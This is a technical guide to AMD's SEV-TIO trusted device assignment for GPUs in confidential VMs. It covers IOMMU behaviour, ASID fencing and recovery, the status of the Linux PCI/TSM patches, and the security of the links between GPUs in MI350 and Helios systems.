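With guest paging, the guest would supply its own page tables for the GPU, and the IOMMU would apply them before the host's. The driver could then map only the buffers a job needs and unmap them afterwards. The July 2025 preview does not support guest paging yet, so the GPU uses guest physical addresses directly.

This would barely affect programs on the GPU, because the GPU has its own page tables and can present scattered pages as one block. But the guest loses a layer of protection. Once V is 1, the GPU can reach every private page that its privilege level permits, including the guest's kernel and encryption keys. A bug in the GPU's firmware could then compromise the entire guest.

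The guest could limit the damage with privilege levels. Software at level 0 can set the page permissions of the less privileged levels, so it could assign the GPU to level 3 and open only the DMA buffers to that level. The Linux patch does not do this.

Linux developers also disagreed about access to shared memory while discussing the same patch series in March 2026. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *x86/dma-direct*, explained that without a secure virtual IOMMU, the SDTE selects either private or shared memory for the whole device. Gunthorpe (2026), in *x86/dma-direct*, objected that a TDISP device must still be able to reach shared memory. A guest might want this, for instance, to pass GPU results to a network card it does not trust.

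The vTOM field could provide the split if the host mapped shared pages at addresses above the boundary. Kardashevskiy replied that Linux does not use it this way and that he was "not sure why we have it". Until Linux developers resolve this, a driver must not give an admitted GPU the address of a shared buffer. The IOMMU would treat the access as private and reject it because the page belongs to the hypervisor.

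### Why the white paper requires a virtual IOMMU

A guest with its own page tables for the GPU also has to send commands to the IOMMU. The hypervisor usually intercepts these commands and carries them out for the guest. With AMD's virtual IOMMU (vIOMMU), the guest instead writes its commands to a buffer that the hardware reads directly.

In the 2023 white paper, AMD requires SEV-TIO guests to use the vIOMMU, because a hypervisor between the guest and the IOMMU could interfere with the guest's control of its devices. AMD's example is a command to clear cached translations. Suppose the guest removes a GPU buffer from its page tables and stores an encryption key in the same page. If the hypervisor dropped the command, the IOMMU would keep using the old translation, and the GPU could still read the page.

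The guest reaches the vIOMMU through MMIO pages that the hypervisor provides, so it must also verify that they lead to the real vIOMMU. AMD planned a binding procedure for this, similar to the one for a TDI, but the July 2025 specification has no command for it. The preview probably does not need a vIOMMU, because a guest without page tables for the GPU has no translations of its own to clear.

The ordinary vIOMMU would not be enough for a confidential VM anyway. The hardware handles only one 4-kilobyte block of the guest's IOMMU registers, and the hypervisor emulates the rest. According to AMD's IOMMU specification, the hypervisor also decides which error events the guest sees, and the IOMMU copies those events into the guest's log without checking their contents. This design saves time but requires the guest to trust the hypervisor.

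Even this version has not yet been merged into Linux. Suthikulpanit (2026) posted the fourth version of the patches, *iommu/amd*, in July. The Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) programme for October included a session on a secure vIOMMU, which extends the design to SEV-TIO and lets a confidential VM manage device DMA without the hypervisor. The host kernel's support for private DMA and MMIO is also unfinished, and *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) leaves it to a later phase.

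### When the GPU reports an error

When a fault or a forbidden change puts a TDI into the Error state, the host can confirm this with TIO_TDI_STATUS, which queries the GPU for the TDI's current state. A similar command, TIO_TDI_INFO, reads only the ASP's own record, which might still show the TDI as running.

The TDI must be unbound to leave the Error state. Unbinding returns it to Unlocked and destroys whatever the guest had stored in it. The host can bind it again straight away, but the guest must repeat its checks and reload the model's weights.

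### ASID fencing

A fault on the processor's side affects all of the guest's devices, including those that did not cause it. If a bound TDI sends a request that fails in the host's page tables or in the RMP check, the root complex fences the guest's ASID and then blocks all device traffic to and from that guest.

The guest receives no exception when this happens. Its writes to device registers disappear without an error, and its reads return all ones. A driver could submit a job to the GPU and wait forever for a response. The driver should regularly read a register that can never contain all ones and treat a result of all ones as a sign that it has lost access to the GPU.

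AMD does not explain why the fence is so broad. One benefit is that the host cannot disrupt individual transfers and leave the rest of a computation running on incomplete data.

The fence also restricts how an operator can manage memory. Hypervisors often move a guest's pages or supply them only on first use. If the GPU accessed a page that the host had not mapped, the translation would fail and the guest would lose all its devices behind that root complex. The host therefore has to pin every page that the GPU might use.

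To restore the connection, the operator takes these steps:

1. Read the IOMMU's event log to find the cause. A failed RMP check appears as RMP_PAGE_FAULT and a failed translation as IO_PAGE_FAULT.
2. Correct the host's page tables or RMP entries.
3. Unbind the guest's TDIs on that root complex.
4. Send TIO_ASID_FENCE_CLEAR.
5. Bind the TDIs again, after which the guest repeats its checks and reopens its memory.

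AMD describes step 3 inconsistently. In the overview, it requires the host to unbind only the TDIs on the affected root complex, but in the command reference, the firmware returns IN_USE if the guest has any TDI bound. A guest with GPUs on several root complexes may therefore have to give up all its GPUs. Shutting down the guest with SNP_DECOMMISSION also clears the fence.

The host can check for a fence with TIO_ASID_FENCE_STATUS. For DMA, a value of 1 means an error caused the fence, and 3 means the fence is there by default. AMD's table for this command places the ASID field inside the preceding 8-byte field, so a driver developer has to find the correct layout by testing.

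### Taking the GPU back

In an orderly removal, the Linux guest first asks the host to stop the GPU's DMA. It then has the ASP clear the SDTE and the Validated bits, and asks the host to unbind the TDI. Kardashevskiy notes in the code that the host cannot restart private DMA after the SDTE is clear, because the host still cannot access the GPU's registers.

The driver does not check the status in the ASP's response when it clears the SDTE. It also skips this check when it opens private memory to the GPU, but the omission is more dangerous here. A hostile host could forward the request with the wrong TDI record, so the ASP returns an error to the guest. If the driver missed the error, it would continue as though the GPU had lost access, while the GPU could still write to pages that the guest had reused.

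The host can also take the GPU back without the guest's help. According to the white paper, unbinding works even if the guest or the GPU has stopped responding, or if someone has removed the GPU from the server. If the GPU does not respond, the host sets the FORCE bit in TIO_TDI_UNBIND, and the firmware releases the TDI's resources without waiting.

The firmware specification is less clear about crashed guests. Before an ordinary unbind, the firmware checks that the TDI's MMIO pages are in the Pre-Guest state, in which the Validated bit is clear. A crashed guest leaves these bits set. The hardware clears a page's Validated bit when the hypervisor changes the page's RMP entry, but AMD does not describe how the host should return a crashed guest's MMIO pages to the Pre-Guest state. The FORCE option comes before the Pre-Guest check in AMD's list of actions, so it may be the intended solution,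 but AMD describes it only as a way around problems with the SPDM session. An operator should test this case before offering the service.

### Erasing the guest's data

TDISP requires the GPU to erase a tenant's data before the TDI returns to Unlocked, so a GPU that follows this rule cannot pass model weights, prompts or results to the next guest.

A forced unbind weakens this assurance because the ASP finishes the command without a response from the GPU, so the command's success does not show that the GPU has erased anything. The operator should reset the GPU, reconnect it and confirm with TIO_TDI_STATUS that the TDI is Unlocked before assigning the GPU again.

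In either case, the departing tenant gets no proof that its data was erased and has to trust the GPU's firmware. As a precaution, the guest can overwrite its buffers in GPU memory before it releases the GPU. Overwriting the buffers does not erase data in the GPU's caches and registers, and a guest that crashes cannot do it.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
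| PVALIDATE raises a general protection exception | The page belongs to a device | Send TIO_MSG_MMIO_VALIDATE_REQ to the ASP |
| MMIO validation returns status 10 | The host mapped the range with pages larger than 4 KB | Have the host remap it with 4 KB pages |
| MMIO validation returns status 7 or 9 | The host mapped the wrong pages, or the guest requested pages outside the range | Compare the request with the interface report, and reject the GPU if the host's mapping is wrong |
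| A register page that worked earlier raises an exception | The hypervisor changed its RMP entry | Treat it as a possible attack and stop using the GPU |
| The SDTE write returns status 2 | The host has unbound the TDI | Bind it again and repeat all checks |
| Register reads return all ones and writes have no effect | An ASID fence, or a GPU that has lost power or left the server | Check TIO_ASID_FENCE_STATUS, then clear the fence or disconnect the GPU |
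| TIO_ASID_FENCE_CLEAR returns IN_USE | The guest still has a TDI bound | Unbind the guest's remaining TDIs and try again |
| TIO_TDI_STATUS reports ERROR | The GPU detected a fault or a forbidden change | Unbind the TDI, bind it again and repeat all checks |
| Commands return RESYNC_REQUIRED or SPDM_ERROR | The session between the ASP and the GPU has failed | Unbind the GPU's TDIs, then disconnect and reconnect the GPU |
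| Unbinding does not finish | The GPU has stopped responding | Set FORCE, reset the GPU and confirm that the TDI is Unlocked before reuse |

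## Linux and driver support

Linux 6.19 introduced mainline host code that can connect the ASP to a suitable GPU and encrypt the link between the GPU and the processor. No release up to 7.2 can admit the GPU into a guest, and there is no sign that 7.3 can. Linux 7.3, the newest release as of early December 2026, came out on 18 October (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Binding a GPU, accepting it and opening private memory to it requires development branches that AMD publishes on GitHub.

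### A shared plan in four phases

Trusted device assignment affects the kernel's PCI code, IOMMU drivers, memory management and KVM, the part of Linux that runs VMs. Developers for Intel, Arm and RISC-V processors have to change much of the same code for their own confidential VMs. According to slides from the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference, changes on this scale are possible only through "multi-architecture consensus".

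AMD's developers first pursued their own design. In 2024 Kardashevskiy proposed a new kernel module that would detect suitable devices, bind them to VMs and store their certificates and measurements. In a reply to *pci/tdisp*, Dan Williams objected that AMD had not explained why it was ignoring PCI/TSM, a shared design that the PCI maintainer Bjorn Helgaas had already approved. Kardashevskiy posted a second version with 22 patches, *TSM: Secure VFIO, TDISP, SEV TIO*, in February 2025. By November AMD had moved to the shared design and was submitting its work in smaller pieces, which Kardashevskiy said in *PCI/TSM: Enabling core infrastructure* would streamline merging.

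The shared plan has four phases:

1. **Link encryption.** The host opens the SPDM session and encrypts the PCIe link.
2. **Lock and accept.** The guest locks the TDI, reads its interface report and moves it to Run.
3. **Secure MMIO and DMA.** Changes to the host's KVM and IOMMU code give the TDI private register pages and access to the guest's private memory.
4. **Device attestation.** The guest receives the device's certificates and measurements.

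This order makes the code easier to review, but it puts the most important check last. A kernel with only the first three phases could give a GPU direct access to private memory without giving the guest a standard way to find out who made the GPU or which firmware it runs.

### What Linux 6.19 merged

Williams, in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, lists the main parts of the first phase:

- the PCI/TSM core, which coordinates device authentication and link encryption and will later manage the TDISP states
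- AMD's driver, which sets up link encryption through the ASP
- helper functions for IDE and the SPDM mailbox, which drivers for other processors can use
- "skeleton" support for binding a TDI and passing on a guest's requests

Three processor vendors had written drivers for the core, but only AMD's went into this release. Williams expected the others to follow in the next one. Discussion of *coco/tdx-host*, part of Intel's driver series, was still going on in July 2026.

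Williams also explains why Linux leaves the encryption keys to the TSM even though an ordinary driver could run the same protocol. A confidential VM will later need the TSM to vouch for the device, which the TSM could not do if the host had set the keys, because the VM does not trust the host. In addition, only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to put keys into the root port.

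The core divides its work into link operations, which a host uses, and security operations, which a guest uses. According to the Linux kernel's *drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025), the merged code defines the link operations but has only placeholders for the security operations. It also supports the parallel connections that the ASP allows, with one outstanding command per device.

An administrator connects a GPU through the `tsm/connect` file described earlier. If the GPU has virtual functions, the `dsm` file shows which device acts as a function's security manager, and the `bound` file shows whether the function has entered a TDISP operational state. AMD's merged driver does not bind TDIs, so `bound` is not yet useful on a mainline AMD host.

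The core also adds an `authenticated` file. When the `tsm/` directory is present, this file only repeats the connection state. The ASP does not validate the device's certificate chain, so on an AMD host a counterfeit GPU with a self-generated certificate could appear as authenticated.

Encrypting the link between a confidential VM and a device stops the host from reading packets in transit, but a guest on Linux 6.19 still has to copy its data through shared memory, where the host can read it. KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) therefore also gives a misleading impression when its summary says that this encryption prevents the host's operating system from snooping on DMA traffic. Williams claims only that the release authenticates devices and may protect against someone who taps the PCIe connection.

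Williams reverted "Report active IDE streams", a feature listed in the merge message, on 23 January 2026, before the release, according to the history of the Linux kernel's *include/linux/tsm.h, branch v6.19.12* (2026). An administrator who follows the original message may therefore look for a report that the release does not provide.

The core also limits which GPUs can connect. *PCI/TSM: Support connecting to PCIe CMA devices* (Francis, 2026) proposed extending the core to devices that can authenticate themselves but may lack both IDE and TDISP. The patch was still waiting for Williams's opinion in June. Without such a change, a GPU that offers only SPDM would not get a `tsm/` directory, even if its mailbox works.

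### The guest patches of February 2026

AMD's second phase is a series of nine patches for the guest, which Kardashevskiy posted on 25 February 2026. The series adds 1,129 lines, 707 of them in a new file called `tio.c` in the guest's SEV driver. The patches do the following:

| Patches | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Read the interface report and the status of a TDI |
| 3 | Let the guest's SEV driver consist of several source files |
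| 4 to 6 | Stop Linux from treating an accepted device's DMA memory as shared |
| 7 | Lock, accept and unlock a device through SEV-TIO |
| 8 | Avoid unnecessary writes to a device's Command register |
| 9 | Let an ordinary program map device registers as private |

Kardashevskiy marks patch 8 as a request for comments. The Command register controls whether a device can perform DMA and respond to register accesses, so a careless write to it could count as a forbidden change and put a locked TDI into the Error state. This risk is probably why the patch exists.

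With the series in place, the administrator of a guest admits a device in four steps:

1. Start the guest and load the `sev-guest` module, which registers itself as the guest's TSM. The kernel then creates a `tsm/` directory for every device that supports TDISP.
2. Write `tsm0` to the device's `tsm/lock` file.
3. Write `1` to its `tsm/accept` file.
4. Load the device's ordinary driver.

The guest communicates with the hypervisor through a shared page called the guest-host communication block (GHCB). In patch 7, Kardashevskiy defines two new GHCB requests. One carries encrypted messages that the hypervisor forwards to the ASP. The other is for operations the hypervisor performs itself, such as binding a TDI. The guest checks the hypervisor's list of GHCB features to find out whether the host supports SEV-TIO.

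These patches build on a staging branch that Williams maintains, plus three further changes, and do not apply to a mainline kernel. AMD keeps the complete guest code in the `tsm-staging` branch of its `linux-kvm` repository, and the host needs the `tsm` branch of the same repository. An engineer should record the exact commit of both branches because the interface between them is not stable.

On the day the series was published, Borislav Petkov, who maintains the kernel's x86 code, objected that the main guest patch should be split up. Kardashevskiy replied that smaller patches would be useless on their own. Petkov (2026), in a reply to *coco/sev-guest*, answered that usefulness was irrelevant and that a patch "should do one logical thing only". Splitting the patch would let reviewers check each change for errors, which matters in code that decides what may enter a guest's private memory.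 AMD has to satisfy this objection before the code can be merged, but in mid-April the patch tracker Patchew still showed Kardashevskiy's first version as the current one.

### From Linux 7.0 to 7.4

Williams collects PCI/TSM changes in a shared repository, *devsec/tsm.git*, before sending them to Linus Torvalds. In late July 2026, the repository had tags for changes sent to Linux 7.0 and 7.1 but none for 7.2. The second phase was still in a separate branch, `devsec-phase2`. Its latest commit, dated 5 July, adds a basic test of evidence retrieval, which is part of the work needed for attestation.

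The changes in 7.0 and 7.1 did not complete the guest side either. Adding guest support would require extending the core's main source file, `drivers/pci/tsm.c`, which was the same in the fifth release candidate of 7.2 as in November 2025. Linux normally takes new features only in the first two weeks of a development cycle, so the final version of 7.2 does not have guest support.

The evidence for Linux 7.3 is weaker. *Linux 7.3 released* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a list of the main changes from the Linux news site LWN, and the list does not include PCI/TSM or SEV-TIO. But the list is short and leaves out nearly all of the release's 18,765 changes.

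Linux 7.4 is still in development. OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026) lists the pull requests that maintainers sent Torvalds at the end of the merge window. Those from 28 October to 1 November include a second batch of KVM changes for Arm and RISC-V, but nothing for SEV-TIO or PCI/TSM. Earlier requests in the same merge window could have included SEV-TIO or PCI/TSM changes.

An engineer can check whether a kernel includes AMD's patch series by searching its source for `drivers/virt/coco/sev-guest/tio.c`, which the series creates. If AMD renames the file in a later version, the `tsm/lock` attribute is a better sign. A guest kernel that lacks this attribute for a TDISP device cannot perform the second phase.

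### Who decides that a device is acceptable

A guest should accept a GPU only after examining its evidence, but kernel developers have to decide which software makes that judgement. *PCI/TSM: TEE I/O infrastructure*, a patch series that adds the shared lock and accept operations, proposes recording acceptance in the driver core, the part of Linux that matches devices with drivers. Acceptance changes how the kernel must set up a device's registers and DMA, so the driver core needs to coordinate it with loading the driver.

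The *PCI/TSM* patch for guest operations gives the administrator the `lock` and `accept` files but no rules for using them. Its review thread describes these files as a mechanism and leaves the policy for later. This division is reasonable because the kernel cannot know which firmware versions a tenant trusts, and a tenant may want the decision made on a remote server. A program in the guest can query that server and then write to `accept`.

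The drawback is that whoever writes that program has to put the steps in the safe order. AMD's February code does not yet retrieve certificates or measurements, so an administrator can write to both files in succession without checking either. A startup script that did this would accept whatever device the host supplied.

Arm's developers use the same two files, but in Kumar K.V's *coco/TSM* series, the guest enables DMA only after the comparison of evidence and digests described earlier succeeds. AMD's guest could adopt the same order, because the ASP provides equivalent digests. Arm's series is also unfinished, and its fourth version, from April 2026, is still a request for comments.

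### How DMA leaves the bounce buffer

Linux assumes that every device in a confidential VM is untrusted. It therefore forces DMA through SWIOTLB, the kernel's general-purpose bounce buffer, and marks as shared any memory that drivers allocate for DMA. This is a safe default, but SEV-TIO would have no benefit if the kernel also applied it to a GPU that the guest has accepted.

Three of AMD's patches remove the kernel's assumption that devices can use only shared memory for DMA. Patch 4 stops forcing a TDISP device's transfers through SWIOTLB. Patch 5 stops the kernel from marking the device's DMA buffers as decrypted. Patch 6 changes the code that translates a memory address into the address the device uses. All three changes are needed, because leaving any of the old rules in place could give the GPU a shared page when the SDTE permits only private ones.

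These patches do not settle the dispute between Gunthorpe and Kardashevskiy, described earlier, over an accepted device's access to shared memory. AMD's solution is enough for the GPU's own work, which needs only private memory.

Arm's series is stricter about bounce buffers. Since its third version, it has treated SWIOTLB as a pool of shared memory and barred accepted devices from using it. Linux can also choose a bounce buffer because a device cannot reach a high memory address, and the title of AMD's patch, "Stop forcing SWIOTLB for TDISP devices", does not rule this out. If this happened for an accepted GPU on an AMD host, the transfer would fail the RMP check and could fence off all the guest's devices. If the kernel refused to use the bounce buffer, the driver would instead get an error it could handle.

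### How KVM, VFIO and IOMMUFD divide the work

On the host, any of three parts of Linux could handle binding a GPU. KVM manages the guest and its memory. VFIO lets a program such as QEMU take control of a physical device and pass it to a VM. IOMMUFD is a newer interface that the same program uses to control the IOMMU's translations for the device.

AMD's plan for dividing this work between KVM and IOMMUFD has changed. Kardashevskiy's 2024 slides assigned binding and unbinding to KVM and put a question mark after the guest's requests. By February 2025, his *KVM: SEV: Add TIO VMGEXIT* had given both jobs to IOMMUFD, while KVM still updated the RMP entries for the GPU's registers. This split makes sense because IOMMUFD has the record of the device and KVM controls which pages belong to the guest.

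Developers then turned the IOMMUFD part into an interface for all processors. Kumar K.V, in *Add iommufd ioctls to support TSM operations*, reached the fifth version in May 2026. Its bind operation has to bring the two records together. As Kumar K.V (2026), in *iommufd/tsm*, describes it, IOMMUFD does the following:

1. It looks up the virtual device that QEMU names.
2. It finds the KVM guest through the virtual IOMMU to which the device belongs.
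3. It passes both to the TSM driver, which binds the TDI to the guest.

If QEMU exits or removes the device, the same code unbinds the TDI.

An earlier draft also had an operation for mapping memory. In version 2 of the same series, Kumar K.V dropped it and relied on KVM to allocate the guest's private memory in advance. On an AMD host, a GPU's attempt to access a page the host has not yet supplied would fence off the guest's devices, and allocating the memory in advance would help avoid this.

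The longest argument concerned the guest's own requests. They take this route:

1. The guest sends a request through the GHCB, and the processor hands control to KVM.
2. KVM passes the request to QEMU.
3. QEMU gives it to IOMMUFD, which forwards it to the TSM driver and so to the ASP.
4. The answer returns the same way, and the guest continues.

The host kernel was supposed to carry these messages without interpreting them. But kernel developers dislike channels that pass arbitrary commands uninspected, because a vendor could use one to add private features. The original code therefore required every request to include a scope, such as reading information or changing a TDI's state, and blocked requests outside the permitted scopes.

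AMD's commands did not fit these scopes well. Kardashevskiy listed three kinds: binding and unbinding a TDI, starting and stopping it, and enabling or disabling its MMIO and DMA. The last kind does not change the TDI's state, and he asked which scope it belonged to. Williams (2026), who had by then moved from Intel to NVIDIA, conceded in a reply to *iommufd/vdevice* that scopes no longer served a security purpose. None of the commands were secret, since public specifications described them.

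Williams offered two replacements. The first was a common set of commands for reading evidence, validating MMIO and changing a TDI's state, with extra commands for AMD to switch DMA on and off. IOMMUFD could then check what it forwards, and QEMU could use mostly the same code on every processor. The second was to label each request only with the processor technology it came from, such as SEV or Arm's CCA. Williams leaned towards this simpler option because each technology already needs its own commands to set up a VM.

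Kumar K.V drafted code with such labels, which appears in an 8 June message by Williams (2026) in the *iommufd/vdevice* thread. Kumar K.V had not yet tested it with the rest of Arm's patches and wanted agreement on the interface first. Kardashevskiy (2026) replied in the same thread the next day. Seeking agreement first is justified because Linux developers try never to break an interface that programs outside the kernel already use.

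### QEMU, guest firmware and distributions

QEMU needs changes for each of these steps. It has to bind the GPU through IOMMUFD, forward the guest's requests, and deliver the evidence that the guest checks. The kernel interface was still changing in June, so QEMU developers could not finalize their code. AMD and Intel developers have worked in separate QEMU trees and solved some of the same problems in different ways. An engineer who builds AMD's host branch should use a QEMU version made for that branch, since a standard version may not support its operations.

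The guest's firmware does not have to support TDISP, because in AMD's procedure the guest locks and accepts the device after Linux has booted. The firmware still has to assign addresses to the GPU's registers and memory window, as it would for any GPU that a host passes to a VM. Those addresses must not change after the guest locks the device.

Distributions can include the merged code without enabling it. Debian's source package for Linux 6.19.6 contains Intel's *tsm.c*, the main file of the PCI/TSM core, but an administrator still has to check that the installed kernel has `CONFIG_PCI_TSM` enabled, for example in the configuration file under `/boot`. A distribution kernel with this option can act as a host for link encryption, but it does not contain AMD's guest patches unless the distributor has added them.

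### amdgpu, ROCm and the SR-IOV host driver

Linux operates Instinct GPUs with the amdgpu driver, and applications use them through ROCm, AMD's software for computing on GPUs. AMD aims to keep both out of the procedure by which a guest accepts a device. Once the guest has accepted a device, Kardashevskiy writes, DMA to encrypted memory "should work right away", and the kernel maps the protected register ranges correctly. None of the 23 files in the phase 2 series belongs to amdgpu, and the cover letter does not mention ROCm.

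Whether a driver as complex as amdgpu works unchanged is a matter for testing. An engineer should look at these points first:

- **When the driver loads.** Linux normally loads amdgpu as soon as it finds the GPU, which is before the guest can accept it. The test instructions for Arm's series avoid this by detaching the driver first, then locking and accepting the device, and finally asking Linux to look for a driver again.
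- **Registers that programs use directly.** ROCm applications start work on the GPU by writing to "doorbell" registers, which the driver maps into the application's own memory. These mappings must be private too. AMD's patch 9 handles private mappings through sysfs, the kernel's directory of device files, but amdgpu creates the doorbell mappings itself.
- **Resets.** amdgpu may reset a GPU that has stopped responding. If this takes the TDI out of the Run state, the driver cannot simply resume the job, because the guest has to admit the GPU again.

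A GPU with virtual functions also needs AMD's SR-IOV host driver, and the PCI/TSM core supports this setup. The administrator connects the GPU's function 0 once, and its virtual functions then become candidates for binding. The core does not control the host driver, however, so only the GPU can stop that driver from changing a locked function. Operators should therefore test partition changes and driver restarts while a guest is using the GPU.

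### The devices AMD tested

Kardashevskiy refers to "one of my test devices" in the cover letter for phase 2, so AMD has tried the code on more than one device. The letter does not give their makers, models or types. The only detail it gives is that the main function of one of them does not use private registers.

Patch 9 allows pcimem, a small command-line program for reading and writing a device's memory, to map registers as private, so that a developer can check that protected register accesses work on a device whose driver would not make any. This tests the IDE stream and the RMP entries, but it gives little evidence of whether a GPU driver would work, because a GPU driver moves gigabytes of data and shares registers with applications.

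AMD's phase 2 series is evidence that its developers had TDISP hardware, but not that this hardware included an Instinct GPU. A buyer could ask AMD for a log showing the GPU model, the lock and accept steps, and a ROCm program running afterwards without a bounce buffer.

### Status of each component

| Component | Status | Version |
|---|---|---|
| PCI/TSM core and link encryption | Merged | Linux 6.19 |
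| AMD's host driver for phase 1 | Merged | Linux 6.19 |
| Report of active IDE streams | Merged, then reverted before release | Linux 6.19 |
| Shared lock and accept operations | In a development branch in July 2026; absent from Linux 7.2 | `devsec-phase2` |
| AMD's guest support for phase 2 | Posted in February 2026; reviewer asked AMD to split it | First version, `tsm-staging` |
| AMD's host support beyond phase 1 | In AMD's development branch | `tsm` |
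| IOMMUFD binding and guest requests | Under review in June 2026 | Version 5 |
| Device attestation for SEV-TIO guests | Planned as phase 4 | None announced |
| QEMU | Depends on the unfinished IOMMUFD interface | Must match the host branch |
| Guest firmware | Takes no part in AMD's lock and accept steps | No special version named by AMD |
| Debian kernel | Source includes the PCI/TSM core; check that the build enables it | 6.19.6 |
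| amdgpu | Phase 2 series does not change it or report a test with it | No version named by AMD |
| ROCm | Phase 2 series does not report a test with it | No version named by AMD |
| AMD's SR-IOV host driver | Phase 2 series does not report a test with it | No version named by AMD |
| Test hardware | More than one device, none identified | Not applicable |

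## Using several GPUs in one confidential VM

A large model may not fit on one GPU, so a tenant may need all eight GPUs in a server or all 72 in a Helios rack. SEV-TIO protects the traffic between each GPU and the processor. But the GPUs also exchange data with one another over separate links, which neither PCIe encryption nor the IOMMU covers.

### What crosses the links between GPUs

Software often splits a model across GPUs by giving each one a slice of every layer's weights. Each GPU computes part of the layer's output (its activations), and the GPUs then add their parts together in an all-reduce.

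Suppose a model has 80 layers with two all-reduces in each, and represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes. With eight GPUs, a common all-reduce method has each GPU send 1.75 times the size of the data:

8,192 × 2 bytes × 1.75 × 2 × 80 ≈ 4.6 megabytes per token

For a 1,000-token prompt, each GPU would send about 4.6 gigabytes of activations to the others, although the text is only a few kilobytes. An observer who has the model may be able to reconstruct the text from these activations. Weights also cross the links between GPUs if one GPU loads them and passes them on.

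### The mesh in MI300 and MI350 servers

In an eight-GPU MI300X, MI325X or MI350 server, every GPU has a direct Infinity Fabric link to each of the other seven, for a total of 28 links. According to AMD's CDNA 4 white paper, each link on the MI350 series carries 76.8 gigabytes per second in each direction, up to 20% more than in the previous generation. SemiAnalysis explains that the links use the same electrical circuits as PCIe 5.0 but run AMD's own XGMI protocol. IDE encrypts PCIe packets, so it does not protect traffic on these links.

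AMD advertises a separate protection for these links on the MI350 series. In its MI350X brochure, AMD writes that "Infinity Fabric Link security" helps protect communication between GPUs. In its data sheet for the eight-GPU MI355X platform, it writes that the GPUs "encrypt high-speed GPU communication". AMD (2025) repeats the encryption claim for the whole series in a sales document, *5 Reasons Why*. In these documents, AMD does not name an algorithm, identify who holds the keys, state whether encryption is on by default, or describe a way for a guest to check.

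Encrypting the links would not be enough. They are wires on a circuit board, so tapping them requires physical access. An attacker who controls only software would more likely try to reach one GPU's memory from a neighbouring GPU. If an operator gives four GPUs to each of two tenants, each tenant has six links among its own GPUs, and another 16 links connect the two tenants' GPUs. If a GPU accepts a read request from the other tenant's GPU, it will send the data, and encrypting the link only hides that data from third parties. The GPU has to reject such requests, and its firmware has to stop the host's driver from changing which neighbours it accepts requests from.

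A cautious tenant could have the GPUs exchange data through the guest's private memory, over the encrypted PCIe links, instead of over Infinity Fabric. This would cut each GPU's outgoing bandwidth from 538 gigabytes per second to about 55. The Infinity Fabric links would still be there, so the GPUs would have to reject unwanted requests.

### The MI455X and the Helios rack

Helios connects its GPUs through switches. Each MI455X has 36 links, three to each of 12 Ethernet switches, and the links carry UALink over Ethernet (UALoE). Even two GPUs in the same tray communicate through a switch, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. An operator could reconfigure the switches in software to copy or redirect traffic without touching the wiring, so link encryption matters more in Helios than on a single board.

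In the CDNA 5 white paper, AMD describes a cryptographic unit in the GPU's UALoE interface that "optionally" secures traffic with AES-256-GCM. The paper does not state who can turn the unit off or whether it is on by default. AMD adds that when a guest uses several GPUs, its security domain is "transparently extended" to cover the communication between them. This is convenient for programmers, but a tenant also needs evidence that the encryption is on.

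AMD presented the rack's security design at the Hot Chips conference in August. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the design includes "universal link encryption with fast key rotation". Changing keys often makes sense with AES-GCM, because a sender must never use the same counter value twice under one key. If the counter had 32 bits and each packet carried 256 bytes, a link sending 50 gigabytes per second would run out of values in 22 seconds. The report does not identify who generates the new keys.

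ServeTheHome also reports that, according to a footnote on AMD's slide, a malicious hypervisor can undermine some integrity guarantees on the current MI455X, although the data and the model remain confidential. This exception is serious because a hypervisor that could alter weights or activations might change a model's answers without reading them. The article does not list the affected guarantees.

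The footnote also conflicts with the CDNA 5 white paper, where AMD promises confidentiality and integrity. The footnote is more credible because AMD has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. A tenant who needs correct results as well as confidentiality should ask AMD exactly what the hypervisor can change.

### The security layer of UALink

AMD helped develop UALink, an industry standard for links between accelerators. According to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*, the standard's developers first left security to higher layers of software and added a security layer, UALinkSec, in later drafts.

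*Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes two kinds of attacker. One has physical access and may have placed a device on the link to read or change traffic. The other is the infrastructure provider or another tenant in the same pod, which is a group of accelerators connected by UALink. UALinkSec encrypts requests and responses at the sending accelerator, and only the receiving accelerator decrypts them, so the switches carry ciphertext. The tenant's trusted execution environment configures the protection. Kalyanasundharam gives AMD SEV as an example of such an environment.

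UALinkSec requires encryption but makes integrity and replay protection optional. A tenant should insist on both. AES-GCM encrypts data by XORing it with a pseudorandom bit stream, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. Without an integrity check, a malicious switch could corrupt activations even if it can't read them.

It is unclear whether Helios uses UALinkSec. The first Helios systems all use UALoE, and versions with native UALink will follow, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). AMD's choice of AES-256-GCM fits the standard, since Secure-IC's *UALinkSec Engine* also uses it. But AMD does not mention UALinkSec in the CDNA 5 white paper and writes that UALoE links use the Infinity Fabric protocol. UALinkSec protects the message channels of UALink's own protocol, so AMD may have built a similar but separate mechanism.

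| Question | MI350 series | MI455X in Helios | UALinkSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which algorithm? | Not stated | AES-256-GCM | AES-GCM |
| Who controls the keys? | Not stated | Not stated | The tenant's trusted environment configures the protection |
| Is it on by default? | Not stated | Optional; default not stated | Encryption compulsory, integrity optional |
| Can a guest verify it? | No published method | No published method | The tenant's environment sets it up |

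### Switches, virtual pods and the fabric manager

An operator can divide a Helios rack into virtual pods (vPods). GPUs in the same vPod can communicate with one another but not with the rest of the rack. According to AMD's July sales document, a vPod can have 4 to 72 GPUs, and its trays need not be adjacent. In the UALink standard, the operator creates virtual pods by dividing each switch's ports into groups that cannot exchange traffic.

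AMD Fabric Manager configures the network and the vPods. It runs as a cluster of three nodes on the switches, independently of the software on the hosts. A second program, AMD Fabric OS, controls the switches directly, as described in AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026).

vPods protect tenants from one another, but the operator decides where the boundaries are. A hostile operator could add its own GPU to a tenant's vPod or have a switch copy the traffic. Whether this exposes the tenant's data depends on the encryption:

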